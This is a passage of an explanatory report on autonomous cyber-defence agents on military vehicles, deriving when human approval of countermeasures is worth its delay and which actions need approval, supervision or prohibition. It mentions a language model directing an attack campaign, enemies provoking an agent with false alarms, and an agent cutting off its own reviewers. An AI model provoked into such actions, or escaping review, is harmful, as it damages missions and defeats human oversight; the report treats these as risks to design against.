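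For isolation, t is 2 seconds and T is 60, so exp(−2/60) is 0.967. Multiplying by 0.9 gives a 0.870 chance of stopping the attack and a 0.130 chance of failing. With q at 0.7 and L at 100, the expected loss from the attack is 0.130 × 70, or 9.1. Adding 15 for cost and 5 for risk gives 29.1.

| Option | Cost plus risk | Chance of stopping a real attack | Expected loss from the attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
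| Isolate the computer | 20 | 0.87 | 9.1 | 29.1 |
| Restore the file | 3 | 0.43 | 39.9 | 42.9 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Shut everything down | 65 | 0.85 | 10.7 | 75.7 |

Isolation ranks first and the full shutdown last, below doing nothing. Isolation prevents 61 units of loss at a cost of 20, which leaves the mission about 14 units better off than restoring the file, which prevents 30 units at a cost of 3. Ranking by the ratio of benefit to cost would put restoration first, because its benefit is ten times its cost, compared with only three times for isolation.

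The formula assumes that the attacker's completion times follow an exponential distribution. An attack then has the same chance of finishing in the next second no matter how long it has been running. The agent seldom knows when an attack began, and this assumption lets it use the formula without that information. With a mean of 60 seconds, 3% of attacks finish within two seconds, 28% within 20 seconds and half within 42 seconds.

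An attack that has to pass through several stages, by contrast, is unlikely to finish in the first few seconds and becomes more likely to finish as it advances. As an extreme case, suppose every attack lasts exactly 60 seconds. If the alarm comes at the very start, every countermeasure takes effect in time. Isolation then scores 27.0, restoring the file 31.0 and a full shutdown 65.0, which is now better than doing nothing at 70.0. If the alarm comes after 45 seconds, restoring the file takes too long and scores 73.0, while the other scores stay the same. Isolation has the best score in all these cases, but its lead over restoration varies from 4 points to 46.

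The formula also leaves out any damage done before the attack is complete. Because it is an average, it can favour an option even though it carries a small risk of losing the vehicle. A hard limit on the worst plausible outcome can guard against that.

### How easily the order changes

Isolation leads restoration by almost 14 points, but how secure that lead is depends on which estimate is wrong. For each estimate, the table gives the value at which restoring the file would take the lead if no other estimate changed, next to the range from the earlier estimates.

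| Estimate | Value used | Restoring the file leads if it is | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the alarm is real | 0.7 | below about 0.39 | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| Cost of isolating the computer | 15 | above about 29 | 5 to 40 |
| Chance that restoring stops the attack | 0.6 | above about 0.88 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| Time to restore the file | 20 s | no value is low enough | 12 to 45 s |

The threshold for the alarm is the value of q at which the two options have equal expected losses. Restoring the file has an expected loss of 3 + 57.0q and isolation 20 + 13.0q, so the threshold is about 0.39. With the detector in the example, q reaches that value when roughly one case in fifteen is an attack. In the quiet camp, where q is about 0.08, the expected loss is about 8 for both restoring the file and doing nothing, and 21 for isolation. The rule by Lee and colleagues would still respond there,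 because a real attack would do 100 units of damage and isolation would do far less.

On patrol, the cost of isolation is the only value that could plausibly cross its threshold. If the crew is receiving orders through the computer and the cost is 40, isolation scores 54.1 and restoring the file is better. So the agent would gain more from asking the crew whether they need the computer than from asking an analyst for a better estimate of q.

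Changing one estimate at a time can miss combinations that change the order. If restoring the file takes 12 seconds and works 80% of the time, both within their ranges, it scores 27.2 and beats isolation. An operator who sees only "29.1" and "42.9" cannot know any of this, so the agent should report the thresholds along with the order.

### Plans with several steps

The options so far have been single actions, but a plan can also contain conditions, which may change the ranking. For example, the agent could restore the file first, check after 25 seconds whether an attack is still running, and isolate the computer only if it is. If the check never errs and isolation still works 90% of the time, this plan scores 30.5, slightly worse than immediate isolation at 29.1, but it avoids isolating the computer when the alarm is false. It ranks first once q falls below about 0.64, which is well within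 the plausible range. An operator would not see this plan if the list contained only single actions.

The number of possible plans grows quickly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, Palmer, Parry and colleagues (2023) give the example of changing a firewall rule. An agent has to choose what to do with the rule, whether it allows or denies traffic, and its source, destination, protocol and port. Even on a fairly small network, this can give thousands of possible actions for a single step.

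In the NATO group's design, the plan may also change while the agent is carrying it out. Action selection sends the first action for execution, and the planner then revises the rest based on the result. A person who approves a five-step plan may therefore, in effect, have approved only the first step. Kott and colleagues also consider letting action selection carry out the whole plan without consulting the planner, which would prevent these revisions.

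### Planning when the agent cannot see everything

Booker and Musman treat the choice of a sequence as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model for a series of decisions under uncertainty. It has six parts:

- S, the set of states the system can be in.
- A, the set of actions.
- Z, the set of observations.
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
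- O(s, a, z), the probability of observing z when the agent takes action a and ends in state s.
- R(s, a), the immediate reward for action a in state s, negative if the action is costly.

The agent cannot see the true state. It maintains a belief state, which gives a probability for every possible state, and updates these probabilities after each action and observation. A policy assigns an action to each belief state, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward.

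The test network has four computers. An attacker can reach either of two targets, but has to take over an intermediate computer first. Each of the four is either compromised or not, so there are 16 states. A sensor on each computer reports "good" or "bad" and is sometimes wrong. At each step, the defender can reset one of the two intermediate computers, reset everything or do nothing. The defender earns 10 points for every step in which both targets are safe, and loses 30 for resetting one computer, 50 for resetting everything and 800 if a target is compromised, which ends the game.

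These rewards discourage constant resetting. A defender that resets the whole network at every step loses 40 points a step, so after 20 steps it has lost as many points as it would lose if the target were compromised. The defender has to judge from unreliable sensors when a reset is worth the lost points.

The best policy can be complicated even for a network this small. In one case, the sensors raised false alarms 10% of the time and the attacker did nothing in 90% of turns. The policy included a long chain of belief states to handle the possibility that repeated false alarms were hiding a real compromise. Some other policies had more than 100,000 belief states and 300,000 connections between them, so a reviewer who spent one second on each belief state would need over 27 hours.

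For larger networks, there is no complete policy to review because computing one in advance takes too long. Booker and Musman instead use a planner that simulates a sample of possible futures and chooses one action at a time. A reviewer can look at the chosen action and some of the simulated futures, but the agent has not yet computed what it would do in most other situations.

Booker and Musman also assume that the attacker's behaviour is fixed, and either known or estimated from data. This allows the planner to exploit the attacker's weaknesses, but the calculated policy may not be the best if the real attacker behaves differently. They note that designers can instead assume a worst-case attacker, which gives a more cautious policy.

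### Who sets the weights

Booker and Musman reply that people can guide the agent without having to check each move. They can set the preferences it uses to work out its moves, such as the value of each mission outcome. They can also enter their own beliefs about the state of the system, prescribe standard procedures for certain situations and restrict the solutions that the planner considers.

This division of labour is sensible for fast, routine decisions. Nobody can discuss 100,000 belief states during a mission, but a commander can agree on a handful of values with the staff beforehand. It also lets the person responsible for the mission judge what matters.

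But a list of values does not make the resulting behaviour obvious. In the four-computer network, ignoring later rewards, a targeted reset that is certain to prevent the loss of a target is worthwhile once the chance of that loss at the next step exceeds 30/800, or about 4%. A commander might find it absurd to interrupt a computer on a 4% suspicion, yet approve the values of 30 and 800 without noticing that they lead to this. Preferences also cannot correct a wrong model of the network or the attacker. Booker and Musman call their agent a dependable and trustworthy partner, but they report no trial with human operators.

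A better way to set preferences is to show the commander concrete cases. Engineers can run the agent on a dozen typical alarms, present what it would do in each, and adjust the weights until the commander agrees with the choices. This would expose the 4% threshold before the mission. Where time allows, someone should still check any action that could disable a weapon or the last radio, because the weights or the model could be wrong.

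The agent should not use the same weights for a whole mission. Kott and colleagues describe a parked vehicle facing a known and probably harmless attack. The main goal is to identify the attacker, so the agent plants a fake password file. In their example of the file restored from a backup, the vehicle may be in combat, and the agent puts the system's integrity first. The commander should approve in advance the weights for each phase of the mission and the conditions for switching between them.

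People can also make the final choice. In what Palmer and colleagues call a slate model, the agent recommends a short list of actions, and a person usually picks one but can choose something else. Some simulated training environments treat a choice outside the list as a failure and end the exercise, so an agent trained in one gets no experience of acting after a person has overruled its recommendations.

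### Choosing in a hurry

The NATO group's design has an urgent mode, in which action selection takes one of the first plans offered instead of waiting for more. Action selection also determines whether the situation is urgent, for instance because the vehicle is in combat.

In urgent mode, the order in which the planner produces its plans can matter more than the ranking, and Kott and colleagues do not require the planner to produce the best plans first. If the planner in the worked example offers file restoration first and the agent accepts it, the expected loss is 42.9 instead of 29.1. The agent could have waited about 15 seconds for the planner to suggest isolation and still done better.

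Combat is also an imperfect sign of urgency, because malware may spread slowly while the vehicle is fighting or quickly while it is parked. A hasty choice can be especially harmful in combat, when the crew may depend on the computer that the agent is about to disconnect. It would make more sense to compare the attack's likely speed with the time the planner needs.

Designers can reduce the problem by ranking responses to common alarms before the mission, so that the first plan the agent considers is one that people have already compared with the alternatives. Hard limits should remain in force however little time there is. The planner that Booker and Musman use also helps, because it keeps improving its answer while it runs and can supply the best one found so far whenever the agent has to act. If even that answer is doubtful, the agent should begin with a step it can undo, because the planner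 can go on comparing alternatives while that step takes effect.

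## Working out how long a human review may take

A person who reviews a countermeasure before the agent carries it out can prevent the harm that a false alarm would cause. But if the alarm is real, the attack continues during the review, so the review is only worth having if it is quick compared with the attack.

### Where the time goes

The time from a break-in to an effective response has six parts:

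- Detection lasts from the break-in to the alarm.
- Planning lasts from the alarm until the agent has ranked its options.
- Transmission is the time the question takes to reach the reviewer, plus the time the answer takes to return.
- Reading and decision is the reviewer's share, including any time the question waits unopened.
- Execution is the time the agent takes to carry out the order.
- Time to effect also starts with the order and therefore overlaps with execution, so adding the two together would count some seconds twice.

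The wait for human review, w, is the transmission time plus the time the reviewer takes. It excludes the time needed to detect the attack, plan a response and carry it out, because an agent acting alone needs that time too. If w may not exceed six seconds and the radio takes two seconds in each direction, the reviewer has two seconds to decide.

In ordinary break-ins, detection takes far longer than everything else. *Nowhere, man* (Sophos, 2026), which covers 661 incidents that the security company handled up to October 2025, gives a median of three days before detection. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 14 days for the cases that Google's Mandiant investigated in 2025, and 122 days for espionage. Planning can be much faster. Booker and Musman cite an algorithm that solved planning problems with as many as 10^56 states in a few seconds, although it may take longer on a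 vehicle's spare computing power. Designers have to measure transmission time, execution time and time to effect on their own equipment.

### How fast intruders move

Security companies publish timings from the break-ins they investigate, but they measure different intervals. CrowdStrike (2026) reports breakout time, the time from an intruder's first access to the first move onto another machine. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) gives the time to data theft in the fastest cases, which Sivesind identifies as the fastest quarter in *The Machine-Speed Mandate* (2026). CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) measures how long thefts by one criminal group took. Sophos measures how soon intruders target Active Directory, the service that manages accounts on many company networks.

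| What the figure covers | Time | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First access to another machine | 29 min | Average | CrowdStrike |
| First access to another machine | 27 s | Fastest case | CrowdStrike |
| First access to start of data theft | Within 4 min | Single case | CrowdStrike |
| Account takeover to data theft | Under 5 min | One criminal group | CrowdStrike |
| First access to data theft | 72 min | Fastest quarter of cases | Palo Alto Networks |
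| First access to attempt on Active Directory | 3.4 h | Median | Sophos |

Breakout time is the measure that best fits the malware on the vehicle, which does much of its harm by spreading from one computer to the next. It doesn't cover attacks that do their harm without spreading. The criminal group in the table, for example, stole data from online services with a hijacked account, so it never had to move to a second machine.

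The average and fastest breakout times suggest very different limits on how long a review can take. If breakout times followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 29 minutes, about one in 65 would still be 27 seconds or less, so a record that short is compatible with most intruders needing many minutes. But a few slow intrusions can raise the average, so more than half of the intruders may have needed less than 29 minutes.

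Kutscher also reports a median of 22 seconds between a first access and its hand-off to a second criminal group, down from more than eight hours in 2022. The interval has become so short because the first group often installs the second group's malware during the initial infection. The second group may still need hours to do any damage, since the hand-off itself involves no theft or move to another machine. The figure therefore doesn't show how long a reviewer has, although Google Cloud (2026) tells public-sector customers that it makes triage at human speed obsolete. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* adds that hand-offs between groups appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025. The figure is still a good reason to treat minor malware alerts as urgent, as Kutscher recommends.

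The time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its use in attacks is a separate matter, and the published figures differ enormously:

- Kutscher estimates a mean of minus seven days, which means that attackers often exploit a flaw before the patch comes out.
- For flaws with public demonstration code, CrowdStrike found that 88% of the exploitation it observed in the first half of 2026 came within 48 hours of the code's release.
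- Sophos found a median of 322 days between the patch or warning and the attack.

Sophos looked at the flaws that intruders had used against its customers. Some of these flaws dated back to 2008, so its median includes many victims who had never installed an old patch. All three figures are useful for scheduling patches, but they do not measure how fast an intruder moves once inside.

These numbers may all underestimate how fast attackers who use AI can move. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026), in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, describe a campaign that the AI company Anthropic detected in September 2025, in which a language model directed standard penetration-testing tools with little human help. They expect future attacks to progress "at the speed of LLM token generation" (as fast as a language model can write). Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*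 says the attackers automated 80% to 90% of that operation, which had about thirty targets.

This explains why attacks could accelerate, but it doesn't measure how many minutes they take. A model that writes instantly still has to wait for scans, logins and file transfers. Investigators disagree about how much AI mattered in the 2025 cases. Palo Alto Networks says AI shortened the attack timeline, whereas Sophos could verify only one use of generative AI by an attacker, a deepfake video, and Kutscher blames most successful intrusions on ordinary human and systemic failures. Since those cases are at least nine months old, a designer should not assume that the 2025 averages still hold.

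### How long people take to decide

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, timed 167 professional security analysts as each judged a queue of 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group saw the verdicts and explanations of a Microsoft AI agent and finished in 50.5 units of time, compared with 56.9 for a control group without the agent. The difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

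The paper gives these times in seconds, which cannot be right. The analysts had a folder of screenshots, attachments and source code to look through for each email, and they could not have done that for 25 emails in under a minute. The figures make sense in minutes, which works out at roughly two minutes per email.

Analysts who had the agent's help spent about 2.8 minutes on each malicious email, compared with 1.9 minutes in the control group, and slightly less time on the harmless ones. This is a sensible way to use their attention, but AI support may therefore lengthen the review of real alarms.

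Two minutes is only a rough guide to how long approving a countermeasure would take. Bono works for the company that sells the agent, although he paid the analysts partly for speed, which gave them a reason to hurry. Judging an email also differs from deciding whether to disconnect a computer during a mission. A reviewer might answer one well-prepared question in seconds, or might want to look at the logs first. The analysts already had their queue open, whereas a duty officer may be away from the screen.

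Preparation probably shortens a review. Kersten, Beelen and colleagues, in *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert*, watched five junior analysts at a commercial monitoring centre carry out 400 investigations. The analysts worked in a disorderly way, often switched between screens and sometimes relied on assumptions instead of checking the evidence. Four other analysts then tried a tool that supported the investigation. On alerts from real attacks, those who used it collected all the relevant information in significantly fewer actions. Kersten and colleagues infer that they were faster, which is plausible, but a designer cannot work out from a count of actions how many seconds to allow.

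### Deriving the review window

The review window is the longest wait that is still worth its cost in delay. To calculate it, suppose first that the reviewer never makes a mistake. If the agent acts at once, the expected loss is the one it used for ranking:

C + R + qL[1 − e·exp(−t/T)]

If the agent waits w seconds for the reviewer, it carries out the countermeasure only when the alarm is real. It then incurs the cost C and the risk R with probability q instead of every time, but the countermeasure takes effect w seconds later:

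q(C + R) + qL[1 − e·exp(−(t + w)/T)]

The review pays as long as the second loss is smaller than the first, which means that

(1 − q)(C + R) > qLe[exp(−t/T) − exp(−(t + w)/T)]

The left side is the harm that the reviewer prevents by rejecting false alarms. On the right is the additional damage from real attacks that finish during the wait. Setting the two sides equal and solving for w gives the window:

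w = −T·ln[1 − (1 − q)(C + R) / (qLe·exp(−t/T))]

In the worked example, q is 0.7, L is 100 and T is 60 seconds. Isolating the computer has a combined cost and risk of 20, so a perfect reviewer saves an average of 0.3 × 20 = 6 units. The delay cancels that saving after about 6 seconds. A three-second review leaves the mission about 3 units better off than immediate isolation, and a ten-second review about 3 units worse off.

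The window for reviewing the file restoration is only about 2 seconds, because the action does so little harm that a reviewer could prevent hardly any.

A full shutdown does much more harm. If it were the only option left, and the agent would otherwise shut everything down at once, the window would be about 24 seconds. But the agent can also do nothing, which in this example has a lower expected loss than an immediate shutdown (70.0 compared with 75.7). A reviewed shutdown is better than doing nothing only if the approval comes within about 16 seconds. After that, the shutdown is expected to do more harm than it prevents, even if the reviewer has confirmed the attack, unless someone can see that the attack is still running.

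The formula therefore gives the right answer only when immediate action is the agent's best option without a reviewer. Immediate action is not the best option in the quiet camp, where only about one alarm in twelve is real. Restoring the file or doing nothing there has an expected loss of about 8, and isolating the computer after a review is better than either if the reviewer answers within a little over a minute.

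### How the window changes with the attacker's speed

For isolation, the review window is about a tenth of the attacker's mean time to completion. The next table shows this window for four attackers and the effect of a two-minute review, as in Bono's trial. The shortest and longest attacker times are CrowdStrike's fastest breakout and Sophos' median for Active Directory, both treated here as mean times to completion.

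| Attacker's mean time | Review window for isolation | Two-minute review compared with immediate isolation |
|---|---|---|
| 27 s | 3 s | 52 units worse |
| 60 s | 6 s | 47 units worse |
| 30 min | 3 min | 2 units better |
| 3.4 h | 20 min | 5 units better |

The two-minute review has an expected loss of about 76 against the 60-second attacker, so the agent would do better to ignore the alarm. The same review is worthwhile, though not by much, against an attacker who needs 30 minutes.

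All this assumes that an attack is equally likely to finish in any given second. If every attack lasted exactly 60 seconds and the alarm came at the very start, a review of up to 58 seconds would add no risk, because isolation would still take effect in time. If the alarm came 45 seconds into the attack, the reviewer would have 13 seconds. Designers who know that a type of attack must pass through several stages could allow more time to review alarms about the first stage.

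The figures also apply only if somebody answers. Suppose the agent asks, waits six seconds and isolates the computer if it hears nothing. An answer after three seconds reduces the loss by 3 units, but no answer increases it by nearly 6. Asking is therefore worthwhile only if the agent expects an answer at least about two times out of three.

However, the formula includes only one benefit of review, the rejection of false alarms. Asking the crew whether they need the computer is also worth some delay, because if they do, the agent can restore the file instead of isolating the computer. Suppose they need it in two cases out of seven, and isolation carries a penalty of 40 in those cases and 5 in the others, for an average of 15. Asking is then worth a wait of about 4 seconds against the 60-second attacker and about 3 minutes against the 30-minute one.

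### How a reviewer's mistakes shorten the window

A reviewer can reject a countermeasure although the attack is real, or approve one although the alarm is false. If a is the probability of the first mistake and b that of the second, the review pays as long as

(C + R)[(1 − q)(1 − b) + qa] > qLe[exp(−t/T) − (1 − a)·exp(−(t + w)/T)]

With invented error rates of 5% for a and 10% for b, the window for isolation falls from 6 seconds to about 3. If the attacker needs 30 minutes, the window falls from 3 minutes to about one and a half, so a two-minute review is no longer worthwhile.

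Rejecting isolation during a real attack is a much worse mistake than approving it for a false alarm. In the example, each percentage point of a does almost eight times as much harm as a percentage point of b. A reviewer who rejects isolation in more than about 13% of real attacks makes the outcome worse than immediate isolation would, even if they answer instantly and never approve a false alarm. A slower attacker does not make wrong rejections less harmful, because the attack continues however much time there was to stop it.

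Human reviewers can make so many errors that no review is worthwhile, however quick. Among the emails that the agent had marked as malicious, Bono's analysts wrongly dismissed 12% of the real threats and accepted 54% of the false alarms he had planted. Those error rates would rule out any review of isolation in the worked example. Reviewing emails is a different task, so this result shows how sensitive the method is to error rates but does not predict how military operators would perform.

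Haste is likely to increase both kinds of error. Booker and Musman doubt that a hurried person could follow the best policy even for their four-computer network. Engineers should therefore measure a and b under the time limit the reviewer will face. If they combine the accuracy of a two-minute review with the delay of a five-second one, they will greatly overestimate the window.

### The argument over machine speed

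An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that having a person make the decision limits the whole defence to human speed. AI can cut the time needed to observe and understand an attack to almost nothing, but it cannot speed up the person. An enemy who leaves the decision to a machine would act orders of magnitude faster. Booker and Musman likewise expect some attacks to be too fast for human approval, and occasionally even for human supervision.

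The worked example supports this for an attack that takes a minute. The evidence in The Cipher Brief is weaker. It relies on the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the mean time between a flaw's disclosure and its first observed exploitation. According to the tracker, that time fell below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026, and may reach one minute by 2028. These figures are relevant to the article's example, in which a person reviews a patch before anyone installs it, but a review of a few minutes makes little difference if exploitation takes a day. The tracker also does not measure how fast an intruder moves through a network.

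The article also argues that if reviewers repeat the AI's work, they lose most of the time it saved, and if they do not, there seems little point in having them. This overlooks reviewers who can contribute without repeating the analysis because they know something the agent does not, such as the driver who says that the crew needs the computer. The objection is much stronger against a remote analyst who sees only the agent's summary. The article also accepts that people should continue to decide routine cases.

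Those who favour human review can point out that many intrusions leave time for it. Half of the intruders in Sophos' cases took more than three hours to go after Active Directory, and data theft came about 79 hours after the intrusion began. SecureWorld's *Alert Fatigue Was the Old Problem. Decision Latency Is the New One* takes a middle position. It favours automating the steps where speed matters more than judgment, and considers how hard a wrong response would be to undo.

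They can also argue that a wrong automatic action causes the damage the attacker wanted. Booker and Musman warn that knee-jerk responses sometimes do more harm than the attack. Dotterrer and colleagues write that agents trained by trial and error are good at choosing containment actions quickly, but struggle with context and with unfamiliar networks. An enemy who learns what sets off the alarm could provoke the agent into isolating one computer after another without breaking into any of them. In the example, each false isolation counts as a loss of 20 units. If such tricks reduced the share of alarms that are real from 70% to 50%, the window for isolation would grow from 6 seconds to about 16.

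The long times in Sophos' data overstate the time available for review, because they start at the break-in and a review can start only at the alarm. In those cases, data theft came 1.87 hours before detection, so neither a reviewer nor a faster agent could have prevented it. Intruders also choose when to attack, and Sophos found that 88% of ransomware attacks struck outside business hours, when a reviewer is least likely to be at a desk.

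The two sides mostly disagree about quantities that these sources do not measure on military equipment. The most important is the time from the alarm to the damage. If it is usually under a minute, requiring approval is practical only for the most harmful actions. If it is usually half an hour, a staffed headquarters has time to review the action. The share of false alarms matters almost as much, since review has no benefit when every alarm is real. The other two quantities are how long people take to answer at night, over a poor link and with other work to do, and how much harm the agent's mistaken actions cause, which depends partly on how quickly someone can reverse them.

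An exercise could measure all of these together. A friendly team would attack a test vehicle or a replica of a headquarters network, mixing the attacks with harmless events that resemble them, while engineers record when each alarm, question, answer and loss of function occurs. The engineers should report the average and median response times and those of the slowest tenth of answers, separately for vehicles and headquarters. If an enemy had faster tools than the friendly team, every review window would be shorter than the one calculated from these figures.

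## Deciding which actions need approval

The review window is based on averages, so it may be a few seconds even for an action that nobody can undo. It also depends on estimates that could be badly wrong. Designers can guard against both problems by sorting the agent's actions into classes before the mission and assigning each class to approval, supervision, automatic execution or prohibition. Under automatic execution, the agent acts and records what it did, and nobody needs to watch. The agent may not take a prohibited action, and an operator cannot permit one during the mission.

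Automatic and supervised actions still involve a human decision, but people make it in advance and for the whole class.

### Six tests

Each class of countermeasure should specify the target as well as the action, because isolating a spare laptop has very different consequences from isolating the computer that carries the crew's orders. Designers can apply six tests to each class and use the strictest result.

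1. Ownership. If the action changes data or runs code on a computer that the unit has no authority to defend, prohibit it.
2. Safety and weapons. If the action could stop the brakes, the steering or a weapon, require approval. Prohibit it whenever the loss could kill someone, for instance while the vehicle is moving.
3. Reversibility. If nobody could restore the earlier state within a few minutes, require approval.
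4. Number of systems affected. If the action interrupts a service that several people or machines depend on, require approval. If it interrupts one person's work, supervision is enough. If it interrupts nothing, the agent may act automatically.
5. Confidence in the alarm. Set a minimum for each action. Below that minimum, the agent has to ask first or choose something milder.
6. Time. If the action needs approval and an answer can arrive within the review window, the agent asks and waits. Otherwise it takes the best action that it may take without approval, and sends the question anyway.

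People can settle the first four before the vehicle leaves. The agent has to apply the last two to each alarm.

The worked example shows how to set a minimum for confidence. An action is better than doing nothing if its cost and risk are lower than the loss it prevents, so the chance q that the alarm is real must be greater than

(C + R) / (L·e·exp(−t/T))

The formula gives a minimum confidence of about 7% for restoring the file, 23% for isolating the computer and 77% for shutting everything down. Commanders should set somewhat higher minimums, because a detector's confidence score may be too high. For isolation, 40% would be sensible, since restoring the file is the better choice below about 39% anyway.

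The last test should not simply let the agent do whatever it thinks best when nobody can answer in time. That would give the agent its widest powers whenever the enemy chose to jam the radio. An attacker who wanted the agent to wipe a computer would only need to set off an alarm and block the link.

The opposing argument is that refusing to act can be worse. If malware is about to take over a weapon and only wiping the computer would stop it, an agent that waits for permission may get the crew killed. A commander who considers this likely can approve wiping that computer in advance, for a specific phase of the mission only. This is much safer than a general rule that lifts every restriction when the agent gets no reply.

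### How the tests sort common actions

The table applies the tests to nine actions. The permissions are illustrative, and a real unit would adjust them to its own equipment.

| Action | Undoing it | What it affects | Permission | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect logs | Nothing to undo | One computer, which may slow down | Automatic | No sending by radio while the unit is hiding |
| Deploy a decoy file or service | Remove it | One computer | Automatic | Approval on a weapon's computer |
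| Restore a system file | Put back the saved copy | One computer, which may need a restart | Supervision | Approval if the agent cannot save a copy |
| Isolate a workstation | Reconnect it in seconds | One user | Supervision, with a time limit | Approval if other machines depend on it |
| Disable a user account | Enable it again | One user, on every system | Supervision | Approval for administrators and for accounts that programs use |
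| Cut a radio link | Switch it on again, but messages may be lost | The crew and headquarters | Approval | Prohibited for the last working radio |
| Shut down a control computer | Restart it, which takes minutes | Driving or weapons | Approval | Prohibited while the vehicle is moving or the weapon is in use |
| Wipe a computer | Impossible without a clean, complete backup | Everything on the computer | Approval | Prohibited until the agent has saved a copy for investigators |
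| Change a computer outside the unit's authority | Often impossible | Someone else | Prohibited | None during the mission |

Some of these actions can cut off the person who reviews them. If the agent disables the duty analyst's account, the analyst may be unable to log in and reverse the decision. If it cuts the radio link to headquarters, headquarters cannot order it to restore the link. The agent should therefore never disable a reviewer's account on its own, and it should set a timer before it cuts a link.

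The table also gives different results in different places. A headquarters may have 200 similar workstations, so isolating one inconveniences one user. A vehicle may have only four computers, each with a job that no other can do. Isolating any of them affects the whole crew and would need approval, but the review window for isolation in the worked example is only six seconds. This is the most common conflict between the tests. To deal with it, the agent can take a milder step while it asks for approval, or the commander can permit isolation in advance.

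### Acting first and letting a person decide afterwards

A holding action is a reversible step that the agent takes at once, so that an attack cannot spread while a person decides what to do. It works as follows:

1. The agent saves whatever it needs to undo the step.
2. It acts and starts a timer.
3. It reports what it did, why, and when the timer will run out.
4. A person keeps the measure in place, extends it or undoes it.
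5. If the timer runs out without an answer, the agent follows its default on silence.

Many permanent actions have a reversible version. The agent can suspend a program instead of deleting it, disable an account instead of removing it, or disconnect a computer instead of wiping it.

The benefit can be large. In the worked example, suppose that the 15-unit loss from isolating the computer builds up evenly over 30 minutes, and that an analyst who never makes mistakes answers after two minutes. If the alarm is false, the analyst reconnects the computer after a loss of 1 unit instead of 15. This lowers the expected loss to 24.9 units, from 29.1 for isolation without review. If the agent waits for approval first, the expected loss is about 76.

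A review that is far too slow to come before the action can still be useful after it, but only if the analyst is accurate. Wrongly reconnecting the isolated computer during a real attack allows the attack to continue. If the analyst does this in more than about 8% of real attacks, and those attacks then succeed, the mission would be better off if nobody reviewed the isolation. The analysts in the Microsoft email trial made the equivalent mistake more often than that.

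The calculation also assumes that a short interruption does little harm, which is often false. A computer that controls the brakes cannot safely restart while the vehicle is moving. An encrypted radio may need several minutes to rejoin its network after a five-second break. A targeting computer may lose its target. If isolation does all its damage in the first few seconds, a later review prevents none of it, and the expected loss returns to 29.1.

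Engineers can measure what the crew has lost five seconds, one minute and ten minutes after an action begins. If most of the loss comes in the first minute, the action is unsuitable as a holding action, however easy it is to undo, and should need approval or a specific permission from the commander.

A holding action may also fail to stop the damage. Isolating a computer stops malware from spreading, but the malware can still destroy data on that computer, and an attacker can program it to do so as soon as it loses its connection. Suspending the malware as well would reduce this danger, if the agent has identified the right program.

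### Limits on many small actions

Permitting an individual action does not limit how many times the agent can take it. For example, an agent in a headquarters with 200 workstations might be allowed to isolate any one of them for 30 minutes. If an enemy triggers a false alarm on a different workstation every minute, 30 workstations, or 15%, will be off the network after half an hour, even though the rules allowed each isolation. At a steady rate, the number of workstations offline equals the number isolated per minute multiplied by how many minutes each isolation lasts, so halving the time limit would halve the number offline.

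Harm can also jump suddenly instead of adding up. If a crew can manage with either of two radios, switching off the first costs little and switching off the second cuts the crew off completely. Counting actions would miss this. The agent needs several kinds of cumulative limit:

- The number of computers that may be out of use at the same time.
- The number of times it may interrupt the same computer in an hour, since a machine that restarts every few minutes is useless even if each restart is brief.
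- The functions that must always remain available, such as one working radio.
- The total expected loss from its own actions. In the worked example, five false isolations at 20 units each do as much harm as the attack that the agent is trying to stop.

Several agents can break a shared limit without any of them making a mistake. For example, if two agents each guard a radio, each could detect an intrusion, see that the other radio is still working, and switch off its own. A shared counter would prevent this as long as the agents could reach it, but Kott and colleagues expect that an agent will often have to work alone because the enemy is blocking or observing its communications. Dividing the allowance beforehand is more reliable. If three agents may isolate six computers between them, each gets two, and the commander names one radio that both radio agents must leave on. However, one agent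 may use up its share while the others still have isolations left.

An attacker can exploit the limits too. Someone who knows that the agent may isolate ten computers could trigger ten false alarms and then start the real attack. An agent that reaches its limit should therefore switch from acting under supervision to asking for approval, rather than being blocked from acting. It could also reserve part of its allowance for alarms it is highly confident in. Neither measure fully solves the problem, because a fast worm may infect 50 computers before anyone answers, and the limit that protects the network from the agent will then also help the worm spread. A commander should set the limits, since how much of each danger to accept depends on the mission.

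### The US Army's exercise and the risks of peace and war

Commanders may want different permissions in peacetime and in a crisis. The US Army examined a related problem on 27 April 2026 in AI Table Top Exercise 2.0, a half-day discussion at the Pentagon with senior executives from 14 technology companies. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes the scenario as a future crisis in the Indo-Pacific in which an enemy used AI to attack Army networks continuously, adapting faster than human defenders could respond. The participants proposed existing tools that could help and looked at gaps in policy.

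The official account does not discuss how much risk the Army should accept, but officials discussed it with reporters afterwards. In Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*, Brandon Pugh, the principal cyber adviser to the Secretary of the Army, asked whether human involvement should vary with the situation and suggested that risk appetite is "perhaps" different in conflict than in peacetime. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, head of Army Cyber Command, said his staff probably needed to work out a "risk acceptance continuum" for AI agents.

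These remarks show that the Army was considering more autonomy, but they don't settle how much it should allow. The exercise was a seminar in which executives made suggestions and officers asked questions, and nobody tested an agent against an attack. The scenario assumed that attacks would outpace people, so the exercise is not evidence that they will. Several of the executives' companies also sell the kind of tools under discussion. The Army planned to try some of these tools with two cyber-defence units, which could produce better evidence.

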